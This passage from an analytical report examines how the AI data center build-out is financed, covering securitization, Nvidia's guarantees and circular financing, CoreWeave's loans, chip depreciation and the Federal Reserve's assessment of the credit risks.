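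Data center owners were already using securitization on a small scale before ChatGPT, so it only partly fits the order in which companies turned to outside money. CommercialSearch's *What Hyperscaler Growth Means for Data Center REITs* reports that Fitch found very little issuance from 2018 to 2020 and much more from 2021, and that issuance accelerated further between 2023 and 2026.

Developers usually sell the bonds late in a project. They borrow from banks during construction, when the risk is highest, and can repay those loans from the bond sale once the building is working. The banks can then lend to the next project. Many large banks earn money at both stages because their investment banking arms arrange securitizations, as Mason (2026) points out in an S&P Global analysis. Smaller banks join larger banks' loans or lend to more modest projects.

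### Borrowing on a stronger company's name

Lenders will accept a hyperscaler's promise to pay rent for 15 years, but they are much less willing to accept one from a young cloud company. A stronger company can solve this problem by providing a backstop, which is a promise to pay the rent if the young company does not.

In August 2025 TeraWulf, a former cryptocurrency miner, leased more than 360 megawatts at its Lake Mariner site in western New York to Fluidstack, a young company that rents out AI computing power. The ten-year agreements are worth about $6.7 billion to TeraWulf. Fluidstack had little credit history, so Google agreed to cover up to $3.2 billion of its obligations. In return, Google received rights to buy shares that could give it about 14% of TeraWulf.

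Two months later, TeraWulf sold $3.2 billion of bonds at 7.75%, due in 2030. The amount matched Google's backstop, which is probably no coincidence. Google had paid no cash, and it won't have to as long as Fluidstack pays its rent. Google gained a possible stake in a data center owner and helped create new AI capacity, some of which can run its own chips.

Backstops like this are often sensible because they move risk to a company that can bear it, but they are hard for outsiders to see. A reader of TeraWulf's accounts would find a loan and a tenant, but the loan's safety depends largely on Google.

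### When the supplier funds its customers

In circular financing, a supplier helps its customers pay for its products. For example, a chip maker might invest in a small cloud company or guarantee its rent. The cloud company can then borrow more, and it spends much of the money on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker reports the sale as revenue, but some of that demand exists only because of the chip maker's support.

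Chip makers can afford this because the build-out has made them rich. The St. Louis paper finds that semiconductor companies took in about $41 billion of operating cash a quarter and invested only $22.7 billion, while paying down debt. Nvidia is much the largest supporter of its customers. Its quarterly report for the period to July 26, 2026 describes several forms of support:

- It guarantees the leases of some neoclouds, up to $3.5 billion.
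- It promises to rent computing power from neoclouds that buy its equipment. They may sell the capacity to someone else if they find a better price, and Nvidia's commitment falls as they do. Hudson Labs, in a summary of the report, puts the total at $29 billion, up from $13.7 billion a year earlier.
- It has signed 15-year data center leases worth about $20 billion, which it expects to hand over to other companies before long.
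- It guarantees part of OpenAI's lease on the SB Energy campus in Ohio, up to $105 billion.

Nvidia says its Ohio guarantee covers only defined portions of OpenAI's lease and power payments, which is narrower than some press accounts in August suggested. The guarantee takes effect in nine phases, as each part of the campus is finished and its lease begins, with the first expected around 2028. The guaranteed amount then shrinks over each 20-year lease, and the guarantees end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. In exchange, the site will host only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions.

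This could be a good trade for Nvidia. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that an AI campus costs $41 billion per gigawatt, about two-thirds of it for IT equipment. At that price, initially equipping the 4.25 GW that the guarantee supports would cost about $116 billion, and replacing the chips later would cost more. Nvidia is risking up to $105 billion to secure sales of a similar size or larger, and it loses money on the guarantee only if OpenAI defaults.

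By October 25, 2026, the most Nvidia could owe under all its guarantees had risen to $118 billion, and it had not had to pay anything under them, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). That is not very reassuring, since the Ohio guarantees have not yet taken effect. Nvidia's size is more reassuring. It made about $63.7 billion of operating income in the July quarter, and at that rate it would earn the full $118 billion in less than two quarters. However, the guarantees would come due in a slump in AI demand, when that income would be falling too.

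Probably well under half of Nvidia's revenue is directly circular, meaning that it comes from customers Nvidia supports financially. In the July quarter, hyperscalers supplied $48.7 billion of its $89 billion of data center revenue, and they can mostly pay with their own cash and bonds. The other $40.3 billion came from AI clouds, industry and other businesses. Nvidia's support is concentrated in this second group, and only some of those customers receive any. The indirectly circular part is harder to estimate. For example, Oracle buys Nvidia chips for OpenAI, and whether it can pay for them depends partly on whether OpenAI can keep raising money.

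In August 2026, Nvidia announced financing platforms with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR, intended to bring in more than $500 billion from other investors (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia expects the platforms to support hardware sales and to provide it with long-term revenue linked to how much customers use the equipment. In a separate post, Nvidia argues that AI data centers have become productive infrastructure, which large investors can finance through repeatable arrangements instead of project by project.

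The platforms would make Nvidia's support less circular in one respect, because others would provide most of the money and bear most of the risk. Fortune (2026) notes that this keeps Nvidia's exposure limited and off its balance sheet, and that the size of each partner's commitment was still unknown. The $500 billion is therefore a target and should not be added to money that investors have committed.

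### What borrowers pay

The interest rate on an AI project mostly depends on who has to pay if the project fails. The table below compares deals from autumn 2026 with some earlier ones. The Amazon, CoreWeave, SpaceX and Fermi rates are from *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which took them from company filings.

| Borrower | Rate | Whose credit it mostly reflects |
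|---|---|---|
| Amazon, convertible notes | 0.75%, plus a right to convert into shares | Amazon |
| Hyperion vehicle, October 2025 | 6.58% | Meta, through its lease and guarantee |
| CoreWeave, loan on equipment serving Meta, March 2026 | 7% | Meta |
| TeraWulf, October 2025 | 7.75% | Fluidstack and TeraWulf, with Google behind them |
| SpaceX, chip lease, December 2026 | 8.28% | SpaceX |
| CoreWeave, newer loans that it guarantees itself | 9% to 11% | CoreWeave |
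| Fermi, loans on turbines and equipment | 12.3% to 16.9% | Fermi and the resale value of the equipment |

These rates are not perfectly comparable because the loans run for different lengths of time and some of the rates include fees. Amazon's rate is low partly because its lenders can profit if the share price rises.

CoreWeave offers the clearest comparison because it is one company borrowing for similar equipment. Lenders charge it 7% on an $8.5 billion loan that relies on Meta's contract, even though they generally cannot claim CoreWeave's other assets if the loan isn't repaid. They charge 9% to 11% when CoreWeave itself promises to repay them. On $8.5 billion, the difference is roughly $170 million to $340 million a year. In late November, CoreWeave was offering lenders another loan based on its Meta contract, for $4.3 billion at 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate, according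 to Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026).

The hyperscalers' own bonds are safer still, but Oracle is now an exception. Microsoft has long had the highest possible credit rating, and Meta's is strong enough to lower the cost of other companies' loans. In July 2026 S&P rated Oracle just one step above junk, and Moody's rated it one notch higher, at Baa2. FactSet (2026) warned that if Moody's cut its rating to match, Oracle's bond prices would probably fall just as it planned to raise more money, while the other hyperscalers had plenty of room before any downgrade. Blue Owl reportedly gets a return of 9% to 11% on its equity in Project Jupiter, which is another indication of how much investors charge to rely on Oracle's promises.

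SpaceX, which owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, signed a chip lease on December 1. The lessor, a company managed by an affiliate of Apollo, will buy up to $51.3 billion of Nvidia-style AI processors and related equipment and rent them to SpaceX. *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026) describes the payments. SpaceX pays 15% before the lessor buys each batch, which comes to about $7.7 billion on the full $51.3 billion. It then repays the remaining $43.6 billion in 19 equal quarterly parts, plus interest at 8.28% a year. If the lessor bought everything at once, the first quarter's rent would be about $3.2 billion and total interest about $9 billion.

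All three big rating agencies rate SpaceX investment grade, yet its lessor wanted money up front and repayment within five years, presumably to avoid depending on what the chips will be worth after that. Four of Nvidia's six platform partners are involved in the SpaceX lease, though Cape Fear Advisors notes that it is unclear from the filings whether the lease is part of the $500 billion program.

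Volta shows how lenders treat a borrower with almost no history. When the London start-up was six months old, it agreed a $10 billion data center deal with Anthropic and raised money from Nvidia at a valuation of $2.4 billion (Young, 2026, *Six-month-old Volta strikes $10bn deal with Anthropic*). Its first building is on a hydro-powered campus in Norway that it leases from a bitcoin miner. By late August, J.P. Morgan was sounding out lenders for $5 billion in debt for Volta (Stanciuc, 2026, *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout*).

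The debt that Volta offered in October had high interest rates and a provision tied to credit ratings. *Volta's $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) interprets these terms as a sign that lenders were nervous. The lenders were mainly judging Anthropic's ability to keep paying, not Volta's assets. Anthropic has fast-growing revenue but lacks the decades of profits that stand behind a lease signed by Microsoft or Google.

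Fermi, a Texas developer, is in a weaker position. Its campus has only a non-binding letter of intent from a prospective tenant, so its lenders cannot count on rent. The site might still become valuable, but the lenders are charging up to 16.9% interest, more than twice what CoreWeave pays on its Meta loan, to compensate for the risk that no tenant comes.

### Two readings of the same structures

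The build-out has arguably found the right investors. Buildings, power equipment and grid connections last for decades. Insurers and pension funds owe money decades from now and want steady income until then, so long-term bonds backed by rent suit them. Outside money also lets hyperscalers build more than they could with their own cash alone, and spreads the risk of a bad project over more people. A borrower that does not have to repay its debt for 20 years is also better able to survive a few bad years.

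The BIS paper calls these arrangements "shadow borrowing" because the obligations work much like debt but mostly stay off the balance sheets of the companies that have to pay them. The arrangements also tie hyperscalers more closely to private credit funds and insurers, while banks provide the vehicles with credit lines. A shock could then spread in new ways if a vehicle could not refinance, private lenders all pulled back at once, or a hyperscaler suddenly had to honor its guarantees. Van Nieuwerburgh adds that the structures increase the debt on individual assets and leave investors relying on a few tenants and on buildings whose future value is uncertain.

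The argument for matching long-lived assets with long-term investors is strongest for the buildings and weakest for the chips. Van Nieuwerburgh's figures put IT equipment at two-thirds of the cost of a campus, and Cleary Gottlieb estimated its average life at only about seven years. PREA Quarterly warns that chips could lose their value before their leases end. Some lenders appear to have allowed for this, since those financing the SpaceX lease will be repaid in less than five years. Long-term bonds that depended on today's chips would be much harder to justify.

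Hyperion may be a good investment for an insurer and still be, in effect, borrowing by Meta. More seriously, shadow borrowing makes reassuring debt statistics less reliable. In the St. Louis paper, debt at the ten technology companies fell from nearly 30% of assets in 2023 to about 25% in early 2026, well below the 34% at other listed US companies. But the paper leaves out off-balance-sheet commitments such as future leases, where much of the new borrowing has gone.

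## What has to be replaced or refinanced while the build-out runs?

After a data center opens, its owner has to keep deciding when to replace the chips, what to charge when a customer's contract runs out, and whether to repay debt or borrow again. These decisions seldom come due at the same time. A loan may run longer than the customer contract that supports it, and a building may outlast several sets of chips.

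Chips are the largest recurring cost. Van Nieuwerburgh's figures imply about $27 billion of IT equipment per gigawatt. Replacing all of it would cost about $4.5 billion a year on a six-year cycle, or about $9 billion a year on a three-year cycle. The new equipment would be much faster, so just maintaining the original computing capacity would cost less. But the difference between the two cycles is large enough that how long the chips last could determine whether a campus makes money.

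### Physical life and accounting life

Much of the public argument about AI chips confuses three different lifespans. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks. Its accounting life is the period over which its owner spreads the purchase cost. Its economic life ends when it no longer earns enough to justify its place in the data center.

Some press accounts say GPUs wear out very quickly. *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* (Sayers, 2026) says they last one to three years and blames constant use, heat and a lack of maintenance. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) traces this claim to a single 2024 post quoting an unnamed Alphabet architect. Another popular figure, a 9% annual failure rate, comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, which faulty chips and memory interrupted 220 times in 54 days. That rate counts every interruption as a failure, although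 a restart fixes most memory errors.

Rates based on replacement records are much lower. At Delta, a US research computing cluster, staff replaced 0.36% of the A100s (the H100's predecessor) and 0.82% of the H100s per year. The H100 rate is based on only about two replacements in five months, so the true rate could easily be three times as high, but even then few chips would break within six years. Google Cloud retired its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch. Individual chips were probably younger, since cloud companies keep buying a model for some time after it comes out.

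Each company estimates the accounting life of its own equipment. A $40,000 chip adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses if its owner assumes a four-year life, and $5,000 if it assumes eight. CoreWeave raised its estimate from five years to six in 2023, and Alphabet and Microsoft had also adopted six years for their servers by then. In January 2025, Meta lengthened the life of some of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened the life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing faster. These opposite changes suggest that the evidence leaves plenty of room for judgment.

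Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, thinks the estimates of the hardware's useful life are too long. He expects the largest technology companies to understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, disagrees, and said in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal (2026) argues in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that old chips that still work do not prove that the accounting is right or that the investment paid off, because judging either requires knowing what the chips earn.

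### What older chips earn

Rental prices are the best public evidence. Zeoli collects these for an H100:

| Date | Price per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Over $8 | Rental during the shortage |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| September 14, 2026 | $2.75 | Spot |

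Spot and contract prices are not directly comparable, but the price of one-year contracts alone rose 38% in the five months to March 2026. A chip's rent therefore depends on how scarce computing power is as well as the chip's age. A forecast that extrapolated the fall in prices up to October 2025 would have been badly wrong about the following year.

Resale prices would be a useful check, but Rajgopal notes that the market for used AI chips is thin and that prices swing with shortages and gluts. Linda Li of Re-Teck, a hardware-recovery firm, argues that owners should plan a chip's next use before installing it (reported in Vincent, 2026, *AI’s GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*). Li's firm would benefit from such planning, but the thin market suggests that few owners can count on a good resale price.

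In Zeoli's example, an early buyer of an H100 recovered the purchase price within two years. The chip cost $40,000 in late 2023, including its share of the server and network, and earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second. If it then rents at recent contract prices, it will earn about $101,000 over six years, half of it in the first two.

A later buyer might not recover the purchase price plus interest. Suppose a $40,000 H100 starts at $2.35 an hour, with the same running costs and hours of use, and its rent then falls 18% a year, as the A100's has since 2020. It would earn about $41,000 over six years, which barely covers the purchase price and leaves almost nothing for interest. This is not a forecast, because buyers today would pay less for an H100 or choose a newer chip. But it shows that the case for a six-year life depends heavily on rents not falling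 too fast.

Zeoli's own complaint is that companies charge the same depreciation every year, although a chip earns most of its money early. While the industry is growing quickly, most chips are young and profitable, so profit margins look better than they would in a stable industry. Zeoli estimates that this adds about ten percentage points to margins, which would disappear if growth stopped, even if every chip lasted as long as expected.

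The usual reply to critics such as Burry is that older chips move to less demanding work. A chip too slow to train a leading model can still run a smaller one or handle jobs that aren't urgent. Alphabet's head of infrastructure said in October 2025 that its seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were fully in use. A100s now rent for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and cost about $0.40 an hour to run. In August 2026, CoreWeave signed a contract that covers some A100s until 2029.

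This is good evidence that old chips remain useful, but it doesn't consider what newer chips could do in the same space. If computing per watt improves by 40% a year, replacing a hall's six-year-old chips with new ones would provide about seven and a half times the computing power on the same electricity. Owners will keep old chips running while new ones are hard to get. If chips became plentiful but power stayed scarce, many owners would have reason to remove working chips that still covered their running costs.

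### When a customer's contract ends

When a contract ends, the owner usually offers the same computing power again, to the same customer or a new one, and rarely moves or sells the racks. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes the limits on the new price. The owner will accept almost anything above the cost of keeping the rack running, because an idle rack earns nothing. The customer won't pay more than it would cost to supply the computing itself, counting the value of the time and risk that renting saves.

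Those limits are far apart, and the price between them depends on which side needs the other more. Microsoft supplied about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and can build its own data centers. In the first half of 2026, CoreWeave's largest customer accounted for only 40% of revenue, mainly because total revenue had doubled. The lower share makes one failed renewal less dangerous, though the second-largest customer supplied another 26% in the second quarter.

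Debt makes a lower price harder to absorb. Under one of CoreWeave's older loans, cutting or shortening a customer's contract does not reduce the scheduled repayments unless the lenders agree. CoreWeave would have to find the difference elsewhere, according to *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

### CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan

Lenders used to avoid most of this renewal risk. CoreWeave's earlier chip-backed loans relied on customer contracts that lasted as long as the debt. The $2.6 billion loan it closed in August 2026 runs for about five years, while the contracts behind it average about three.

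CoreWeave (2026) presented this as a sign that lenders are confident in long-term demand for Nvidia chips. Lenders also charged more for it. The interest rate discussed in early talks with investors was 4.25 to 4.5 percentage points above a benchmark, and the final rate was 5.5 points above it, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). CoreWeave can renew the contracts or rent the capacity to someone else, subject to conditions. From the end of 2026 at the latest, the subsidiary that borrowed the money must take in at least 1.35 times the cash it needs for debt payments.

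The loan covers 70% of the cost of the chips, so $2.6 billion pays for about $3.71 billion of them, and CoreWeave has to find the other $1.11 billion. Suppose it borrows the full amount at once and repays it evenly over five years. After three years, when the average contract ends, it still owes $1.04 billion. What the chips are then worth depends on how quickly they lose value:

| Loss of value per year | Value of the chips after three years | Compared with the $1.04 billion owed |
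|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.90 billion | $0.86 billion more |
| 35% | $1.02 billion | $0.02 billion less |
| 50% | $0.46 billion | $0.58 billion less |

At 20%, the lender is safe even if CoreWeave defaults and the chips sell for 45% below their estimated value. At 35%, the chips' estimated value roughly covers the debt, but the costs of a forced sale would leave the lender with a loss. At 50%, selling the chips would recover only about 45 cents per dollar owed, so the lender would depend on new rental contracts or on CoreWeave's guarantee.

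The middle case is probably closest if rents follow the same path as the A100's. After three years, the chip in the later buyer's example still has about 30% of its six-year earnings to come, equivalent to losing about a third of its value each year. Its value falls faster than its rent because it also has fewer years left to earn. Another shortage would move the result toward the first case, as happened with H100s in 2026.

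A lender would probably rather keep the chips running than sell them. In the fourth year, CoreWeave would owe $520 million of principal and, at the loan's effective rate of about 11%, nearly $90 million of interest. Together, these payments equal 16% of what the chips cost. The later buyer's chip would earn about 14% of its cost that year, slightly too little to cover payments at that rate, but it would earn 30% if its rent stayed at $2.35.

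CoreWeave guarantees the loan, but low rents would also hurt the rest of its business. The company had about $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). It paid $846 million of interest in the third quarter, four times its operating income.

The real schedule differs from the example. CoreWeave had drawn $1.56 billion by the end of September and will repay monthly from February 2027 to July 2031. Its public filings don't give the size of each payment, so outsiders can't calculate exactly how much it will still owe when the contracts end. Cape Fear Advisors points out that lenders expect repayment well before the end of the six years over which CoreWeave depreciates its equipment. The lenders seem less willing than CoreWeave to rely on the chips in their final years.

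### Debt due in 2027

Large companies usually replace old bonds by selling new ones. Several that the hyperscalers sold at low interest rates come due in 2027. Moltzen lists four in the first half of the year:

| Due | Borrower | Amount | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 6 | Microsoft | $4 billion | 3.3% |
| April 1 | Oracle | $2.25 billion | 2.8% |
| April 13 | Amazon | $2 billion | 3.3% |
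| June 3 | Amazon | $1.25 billion | 1.2% |

Another $5.75 billion of Alphabet, Oracle and Amazon bonds matures later in the year, bringing the total to $15.25 billion. This is probably an undercount, because Moltzen lists only $5.25 billion of Amazon bonds, while the *Commitments and Contingencies* note in Amazon's 2025 accounts shows $11.25 billion of principal and interest due in 2027. Interest is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

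In autumn 2026 Microsoft paid 6.15% on new notes due in 2046, and Oracle paid 8.65%. If each company refinanced its first 2027 bond at these rates, Microsoft would pay about $114 million more in interest a year and Oracle about $132 million more, even though Oracle's bond is little more than half the size of Microsoft's. Shorter notes would probably cost less, and Microsoft could repay its bond from cash.

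Refinancing old bonds at higher rates is a small problem for the hyperscalers. Even if all $15.25 billion of the 2027 bonds on Moltzen's list went from the lowest old rate, 0.8%, to Oracle's 8.65%, the extra interest would be about $1.2 billion a year, less than 1% of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent on capital investment in the third quarter. Higher rates matter much more for new borrowing, because four companies raised $50 billion in eight days that autumn, more than three times the total of those 2027 bonds.

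CoreWeave's schedule is much tighter. During the third quarter of 2026, the principal it owes in 2027 rose from $6.2 billion to $11.0 billion, over 80% of the revenue it expects for 2026. Part of the money to repay this will come from customer contracts that already cover particular loans. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43% to 62% of the principal, or about $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion, falls outside those loans, assuming repayment continues at the third quarter's pace.

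CoreWeave says it will not sell more unsecured debt at current yields through 2027. It was preparing a loan at 7% to 7.5% interest, tied to customer contracts. That rate is about half the yield on its junk bonds. It also expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months. Prepayments carry no interest, but they oblige CoreWeave to supply the computing later without collecting that money again.

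Other borrowers with low credit ratings have fewer options. CleanSpark had to offer investors large concessions to raise money, even though it is developing a data center for Meta, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*.

### What a site keeps when the chips change

A grid connection can power any kind of chip and can take years to obtain, so it is usually one of an old site's most valuable assets. Cape Fear Advisors argues that a hall with power, cooling and network connections keeps its value whatever equipment is inside. That claim is mostly right about power but less so about cooling.

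| Asset | Use with new chips | What could reduce its value |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Reusable | Demand moves to another region |
| Grid connection | Reusable up to its power limit | The next tenant needs more power than the grid can supply |
| Building shell | Usually reusable | Weak floors, or too little room for pipes and cables |
| Cooling and internal wiring | Sometimes reusable | New racks draw more power and give off more heat |
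| Servers and network equipment | Often replaced with the chips | New chips need different servers and faster connections |

A rack with four H100 servers draws roughly 40 kilowatts and can be cooled with air. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a later system with 72 chips in one rack, draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. A hall built for the older racks might have enough electricity for a third as many of the new ones, but no pipes for liquid cooling. Halls that already use liquid cooling should be easier to refit, although later systems may need more cooling than the existing pipes can provide.

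While the cooling is being rebuilt, part of the site also earns nothing, but rent and debt payments continue. The cost of the rebuild should still be modest compared with the cost of the chips. Cleary Gottlieb estimates that even a completely new shell costs at most about half as much as the IT equipment. An owner with a good grid connection would therefore often have reason to keep the site, even if it had to replace the building.

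## What happens to lenders and the economy if demand falls short?

Data center owners can lose money even while AI use grows, if it grows more slowly than they planned. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that AI revenue through 2030 will fall $4.9 trillion short of what the owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return. That is nearly as much as the $5.3 trillion of capital spending that Goldman Sachs forecasts for 2025 through 2030. Part of the gap is profit that investors hoped for, and missing out on it would not bankrupt anyone, but the rest is money that somebody has borrowed or promised to pay.

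### How a shortfall becomes a loss

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic earn less than they planned, and the hyperscalers respond by cutting next year's construction. Schmedders, a finance professor at IMD Business School, argues that this could do damage even if nobody defaults and tenants keep paying rent on every existing lease. Investors would mark down shares, bonds and private loans that all depend on the same few companies, and lenders would become warier of financing new projects or refinancing old ones.

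After giving Meta a negative outlook, the rating agency S&P also gave one to the separate vehicles that had borrowed to build Hyperion and a second Meta campus, in El Paso, Texas. An investor who bought both bonds to spread the risk was in effect relying on Meta's credit for both.

Van Nieuwerburgh points out that a hyperscaler with too much capacity might well leave its rented buildings before its own. Its contracts determine when it can leave. Meta's first lease at Hyperion starts in 2029 and runs for four years, so Meta cannot leave before 2033. The customer contracts behind CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan last about three years on average, so many of them will end around 2029. A slump would therefore hurt neoclouds and their lenders well before it hurt Hyperion's bondholders.

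Once tenants leave or default, lenders turn to the guarantees. In June 2026, Apollo and Blackstone created a special-purpose vehicle to borrow $35 billion, buy AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying, the vehicle would sell the chips, and Broadcom, which makes them, would cover any shortfall for the senior lenders. Because of this guarantee, those lenders accepted an interest rate close to Broadcom's own borrowing rate. But Broadcom would have to pay just when demand for its chips had collapsed. In *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp of Chicago Booth compares this weakness to that of the bond insurers before the 2008 crisis.

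Forced sales would also reduce the value of other lenders' collateral. If several AI developers failed together, their lenders would all be selling used chips into a market that is thin even in good times. Many projects could absorb only a small fall in value or income. Hyperion has about $30 billion of assets and $27 billion of debt, so a 10% drop in value would wipe out the owners' stake. Its income is only 1.12 times its debt payments, so it could drop by about 11% and still cover them. These small margins matter little while Meta remains the tenant and pays its rent, but they would be alarming at a site with a weak tenant and no guarantee.

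The owners lose money first, then investors in the riskier layers of debt. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that these investors are high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend mostly to smaller private companies) and other private debt vehicles.

In Hepp's stress test, a severe repricing could take $10 trillion to $14 trillion off the value of AI-linked shares, but it would cause only $60 billion to $140 billion of permanent credit losses. Those credit losses would equal 6% to 13% of the roughly $1.07 trillion of financing that Hepp counts. Private credit funds and specialized AI lenders would bear them first, and would pass losses on to pension plans, endowments and insurers owned by private equity firms. Banks generally hold safer claims. The scenario is illustrative, and about $200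 billion of the financing is Hepp's own estimate of private credit, which nobody can observe directly.

These losses would probably emerge slowly. Many lenders do not rely on short-term funding, so they would not face the kind of run that brought down Lehman Brothers in 2008. Hepp expects something more like a series of failed refinancings, delayed projects and gradual markdowns. Moody's has flagged construction setbacks and loans that come due from 2027 to 2029, according to EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026). Each canceled project would also reduce chip orders, weakening the chip makers that guarantee other projects.

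### What the Federal Reserve counted

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, published a Financial Stability Report on November 13, 2026, with its first section on borrowing for data centers. The table gives the main figures, from Lichtenberg and EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). The seven companies are Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle.

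| Amount | What it counts | Whose |
|---|---|---|
| More than $1 trillion | Signed leases that have not begun | The seven companies |
| More than $2 trillion | Take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees | The seven companies |
| About $800 billion | Debt on the balance sheet | The seven companies |
| More than $680 billion | Debt issued for advanced computing, by October 2026 | The whole sector |
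| More than $1.1 trillion | Outstanding public debt for advanced computing | The whole sector |
| Close to $1 trillion | Exposure to large technology firms, data center developers, SPVs, private credit vehicles and utilities | The largest US bank holding companies |

Advanced computing accounted for about 31% of the investment-grade debt that nonfinancial companies issued in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. A fund that buys these bonds in proportion to the market now puts almost a third of its new money into the build-out.

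The first three rows add up to nearly $4 trillion, but the Fed warns that the obligations are not directly comparable with debt. Debt is money that a company has already received and must repay. Most of the other $3 trillion is money that the companies will pay, or might pay, for things they have not received yet. The $3 trillion is also undiscounted, so a dollar due in 2045 counts as much as a dollar due tomorrow. For example, $1 trillion of rent paid evenly over 15 years is worth about $650 billion today at 6% interest, and less if the rent starts two years from now.

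The total also overstates what companies are likely to owe on guarantees, because the Fed counts the maximum. Nvidia would owe the full $105 billion on the Ohio campus only in an extreme case. Some of the promises are also alternatives to each other. Meta, for example, will not owe both the rent and the guarantee at Hyperion in full for the same years.

The $3 trillion still matters because a company can postpone a project it has only announced but can't easily get out of a take-or-pay contract. The total also leaves out OpenAI, CoreWeave and SpaceX, which have less cash to meet their commitments. The seven companies' real obligations are probably well above $800 billion and well below $4 trillion, and outsiders can't narrow that range much.

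The figure for banks also needs care because it measures how much they have at stake, including claims on very safe borrowers. That amount is far more than they expect to lose.

### Would the losses spread?

The Fed called the banking system sound and resilient. Banks' capital was near record highs, and total business and household debt was moderate, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet that summarized the Fed's report. The Fed was more concerned about other lenders and investors. Hedge funds' borrowing relative to their own money was the highest since the data began in 2013. Leverage at the largest life insurers was also high, and some private credit funds were limiting withdrawals.

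In a speech in Milan on November 16, Fed governor Michael Barr explained how these weaknesses could matter. EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) reports that he was less concerned about direct losses, because the debt behind the boom is still limited and the largest banks have plenty of capital. But if AI investments fell sharply in value, heavily indebted hedge funds might have to sell quickly, which would lower prices and force further sales. Barr also warned that sell-offs can get worse when investors do not know where the risk lies.

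According to Barr, large cloud companies and chip makers have invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and cloud start-ups that buy from them, a form of circular financing. The investors could afford to lose this money, but the recipients depend on it and will eventually need to replace it with revenue from customers.

On November 18, the European Central Bank published *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026). Schmedders summarizes the ECB as warning that AI debt links parts of the financial system, so a loss of confidence could lower the value of several investments at once and make new projects harder to finance.

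Many market participants are worried too. In the Fed's autumn survey, 20 of 23 respondents (87%) counted AI among the main threats to financial stability, compared with half in the spring. This is the most quoted figure, but it overstates concern about debt because respondents' worries also included cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026).

On present evidence, a bust would more likely hurt investors than bring down the banks. Even Hepp's upper estimate of $140 billion is about a fifth of what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend on capital investment in 2026, and much of the loss would fall on investors who cannot demand their money back overnight. The biggest companies also have large profits from other businesses, and rents for older chips rose during 2026, a sign of strong demand. But Barr's reassurance depends on the debt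 staying limited, and the debt is growing quickly.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

The autumn of 2026 provided a partial test. On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite share index fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. Schmedders writes that the companies supplying the build-out lost $4.2 trillion in market value between June and mid-November. AI shares rallied at the end of November, but Xinhua reports that the Nasdaq fell again on December 4, to slightly below its November 5 level.

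The strongest borrowers still raised more than $50 billion in the eight days ending on November 5. Weaker borrowers had a harder time, and yields on some AI bonds and loans reached double digits, according to 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026). Elon Musk warned that hundreds of neoclouds could fail, but his company SpaceX also rents out AI computing and would gain from fewer rivals.

Bond prices fell partly because so much new debt was on sale. By late October, the bond investor Pimco had sold about half of its Hyperion debt and half of its debt from an Oracle data center at a profit, before heavy new borrowing pushed prices down. The pressure is likely to continue. The OECD's *Corporate debt market outlook in a transforming world* projects that nine large companies will make $4.1 trillion of capital investments from 2026 to 2030. If they raised half of that from bonds, their annual borrowing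 would equal 15% of the world's usual annual corporate bond issuance.

Investors can insure against a borrower's default by buying a credit default swap, whose seller covers the loss in return for a yearly premium. 金融界 reports that in late October the cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, Broadcom and SpaceX rose to levels more typical of junk-rated companies. The rise was less surprising for Oracle, whose rating was already close to junk, than for SpaceX.

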